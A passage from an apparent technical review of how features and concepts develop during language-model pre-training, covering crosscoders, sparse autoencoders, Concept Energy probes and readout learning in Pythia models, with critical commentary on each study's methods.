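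This reply works for questions about one set of weights, as long as backup components don't distort the test's result. It doesn't show whether the network had to learn the structure or whether another run would produce it. Biderman and colleagues accept that explaining a finished model's output has practical uses, such as showing compliance with rules, but they consider it scientifically limited.

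### One dictionary for many checkpoints

A neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers study features instead. A feature is a direction in a network's activations that ideally represents one concept, such as plural nouns. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of such directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Training a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint makes features hard to track over time, because feature 12 in one dictionary may not match feature 12 in the next.

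A crosscoder learns one dictionary for all the checkpoints together. It reads every checkpoint's activation on the same token and calculates a single activity for each feature. Each feature also has a separate direction for each checkpoint:

rebuilt activation at checkpoint t = constant for t + sum over features of (activity on the token × direction at t)

Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activations and large contributions from features. If a feature is useless at some checkpoint, the second penalty shrinks its direction at that checkpoint almost to zero. Researchers can therefore use the direction's length as a measure of the feature's strength and plot it against training steps. Suppose a plural-noun feature has an activity of 2 on "keys", and its direction has a length of 0 at step 500, 0.5 at step 2,000 and 1 at the end. Its contribution to the activation then grows from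 0 to 1 to 2.

### How features develop in Pythia

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, were the first to apply crosscoders to training. They trained crosscoders with up to 98,304 features on activations from a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B at 32 checkpoints. The crosscoders reconstructed the activations about as well as autoencoders trained on each checkpoint separately.

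Most features followed one of two courses. Some existed in the untrained network, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later times, some abruptly and some gradually. Most of this second group lasted for over 60 per cent of the 32 checkpoints. Only 21 checkpoints come from step 1,000 onwards, so a feature that formed then had to last almost to the end. Around step 1,000, most features also changed direction so much that their new directions were nearly at right angles to their old ones.

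Ge and colleagues interpret this as a phase of statistical learning followed by a phase of feature learning, in line with earlier evidence that transformers learn in two stages. In a sample of 100 features that a language model had rated for complexity, more complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31.

In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and most induction features appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues see this order as consistent with induction heads depending on previous-token heads. But other researchers found induction heads in Pythia models by about step 1,500, before most of the induction features appeared. The features may reflect later refinements of what those heads make possible.

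They estimated how much each feature affects the score on tasks such as subject–verb agreement, and they report causal connections between features and performance. Their estimate relies on the same straight-line approximation as edge attribution patching, so it can be wrong in the same way.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, tracked a feature's effect on a task instead of its strength. They trained crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time and used integrated gradients to estimate how removing each feature would change subject–verb agreement. They then calculated

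share at a checkpoint = size of the effect there / sum of the sizes at all the checkpoints

The table gives three features from Pythia-1B, with checkpoints labelled by the number of training tokens.

| The feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

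Accuracy rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to over 90 per cent at 4 billion, then stayed level. Many of the features with the largest effects at 286 billion tokens had little effect at 4 billion, so features, like circuits, kept changing while accuracy stayed level. The later features also tended to be more abstract, judging by labels that people assigned by hand. The shares do not measure the size of an effect, and three checkpoints are too few to show when a change between 4 and 286 billion tokens happened.

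### What the dictionary adds

A crosscoder's features depend on which checkpoints it is given. *Learning to Read Out* shows this with a similar dictionary for the readout, the matrix of weights that turns the final residual stream into logits. In Pythia-1B, 24 per cent of the readout's features peaked early and decayed, but only 0.02 per cent did when the researchers left out the checkpoints before step 256. Some of this drop is expected, because a dictionary cannot show a peak in a part of training it did not cover.

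The timing of the overall change was much more stable. The researchers fitted 21 dictionaries to Pythia models, and with 20 of them, the readout reorganised most between steps 512 and 1,600. With the other, it reorganised most in the neighbouring window. This agreement makes the date more trustworthy than any count of early or late features.

The design of a crosscoder can also create apparent turnover. Each feature has only one activity per token, shared by all checkpoints, so it cannot respond only to "woman" at first and gradually extend to all nouns for people. The crosscoder must represent such a change as one feature that fades and another that grows. Ge and colleagues also found a few cases in which the crosscoder split what looked like one concept into several features.

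Biderman and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders find plausible features even in networks with random weights, so interpretable features don't prove that a network has learned anything. Such features may reflect patterns in the text rather than how the network processes it.

### Concept Energy

Researchers can avoid the dictionary by choosing a concept in advance and training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that training is putting any pressure on it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of that pressure called Concept Energy.

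They start with the directions in the residual stream that the probe uses, which they call the concept's subspace. They then calculate the gradient of the next-token loss, which shows how the loss would respond to small changes in the stream. The measure has three steps:

share = squared size of the gradient within the subspace / squared size of the whole gradient

engagement = log₂(share / share expected for random directions)

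Concept Energy = engagement for the real concept − engagement for a control

Both sizes are sums over many tokens. The control is a probe trained on labels assigned at random to each word, so it can succeed only by memorising them. Suppose the stream has 1,000 dimensions and the probe uses 10. Random directions would then capture 1 per cent of the squared gradient. If the concept's directions capture 8 per cent, their engagement is 3. If the control's capture 2 per cent, their engagement is 1, and the Concept Energy is 2.

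Wang and colleagues tracked 12 concepts, such as parts of speech and word frequency, at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. For parts of speech and the other concepts that sort words into categories, Concept Energy mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000. They compared the date of the peak with the point where the probe improved fastest, after subtracting the control probe's score. The result depended on how they dated the energy:

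| Date used for Concept Energy | Pythia-410M: before / same / after the probe | Pythia-1B: before / same / after the probe |
|---|---|---|
| First clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest peak | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the total energy | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

The paper's main claim, that the loss usually concentrates on a concept before the probe improves most, is based on the first row. About 45 per cent of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak, so choosing the first one favours an early date. The last row gives little support for a consistent order. The repeated peaks suggest that the loss can concentrate on a concept again long after a probe can read it.

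For subject–verb agreement in Pythia-410M, the probe improved fastest at around step 300, and Concept Energy peaked at about the same time. The model's accuracy on BLiMP's agreement tests rose fastest later, at around step 1,400. The probe reached 93 per cent only after about 1,000 steps, and a baseline that used only the last word before the verb scored 85 per cent, so some of the probe's early success may come from that one word.

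### Information the model does not yet express

Wang and colleagues warn that Concept Energy is not evidence that a model uses a concept. The probe's directions may also carry other information correlated with the concept, and the loss could be sensitive to that information instead. Showing that the model uses the concept requires an intervention such as ablation.

Larger models also show a gap between the information in their activations and their behaviour. *Learning to Read Out* found that by step 512 of training, a probe on Pythia-6.9B's activations could tell almost perfectly whether a subject was singular or plural, but the model still chose between verbs such as "is" and "are" at chance. Applying the readouts of other intermediate checkpoints to the same activations did no better.

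Applying a later readout to early activations sometimes seems to improve accuracy. On Pythia-1B's activations at step 1,000, replacing the readout with the final one raised agreement accuracy from 80 to 92.5 per cent. To find the source of this gain, the researchers rebuilt the final readout from dictionary features. Removing eight features lowered accuracy from 90 to 49 per cent, while removing similar random features had no such effect. This is good evidence that the rebuilt readout depends on those eight features. But the test combines early activations with a late readout, so it does not show what the model itself was using at step 1,000.

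The same researchers also trained models with 31 million parameters that differed only in how fast the readout learned. With a faster readout, its features peaked earlier, and information that a probe could already read appeared sooner in the models' outputs. The models' losses differed widely early in training but ended within 0.06 of one another. The early part of a loss curve can therefore depend on how quickly the readout learns to use what the other layers already represent. The effect may be smaller in larger models, because the readout held about 42 per cent of the parameters in these small models but holds only about 10 per cent in Pythia-1B. The researchers also ran each setting only once.
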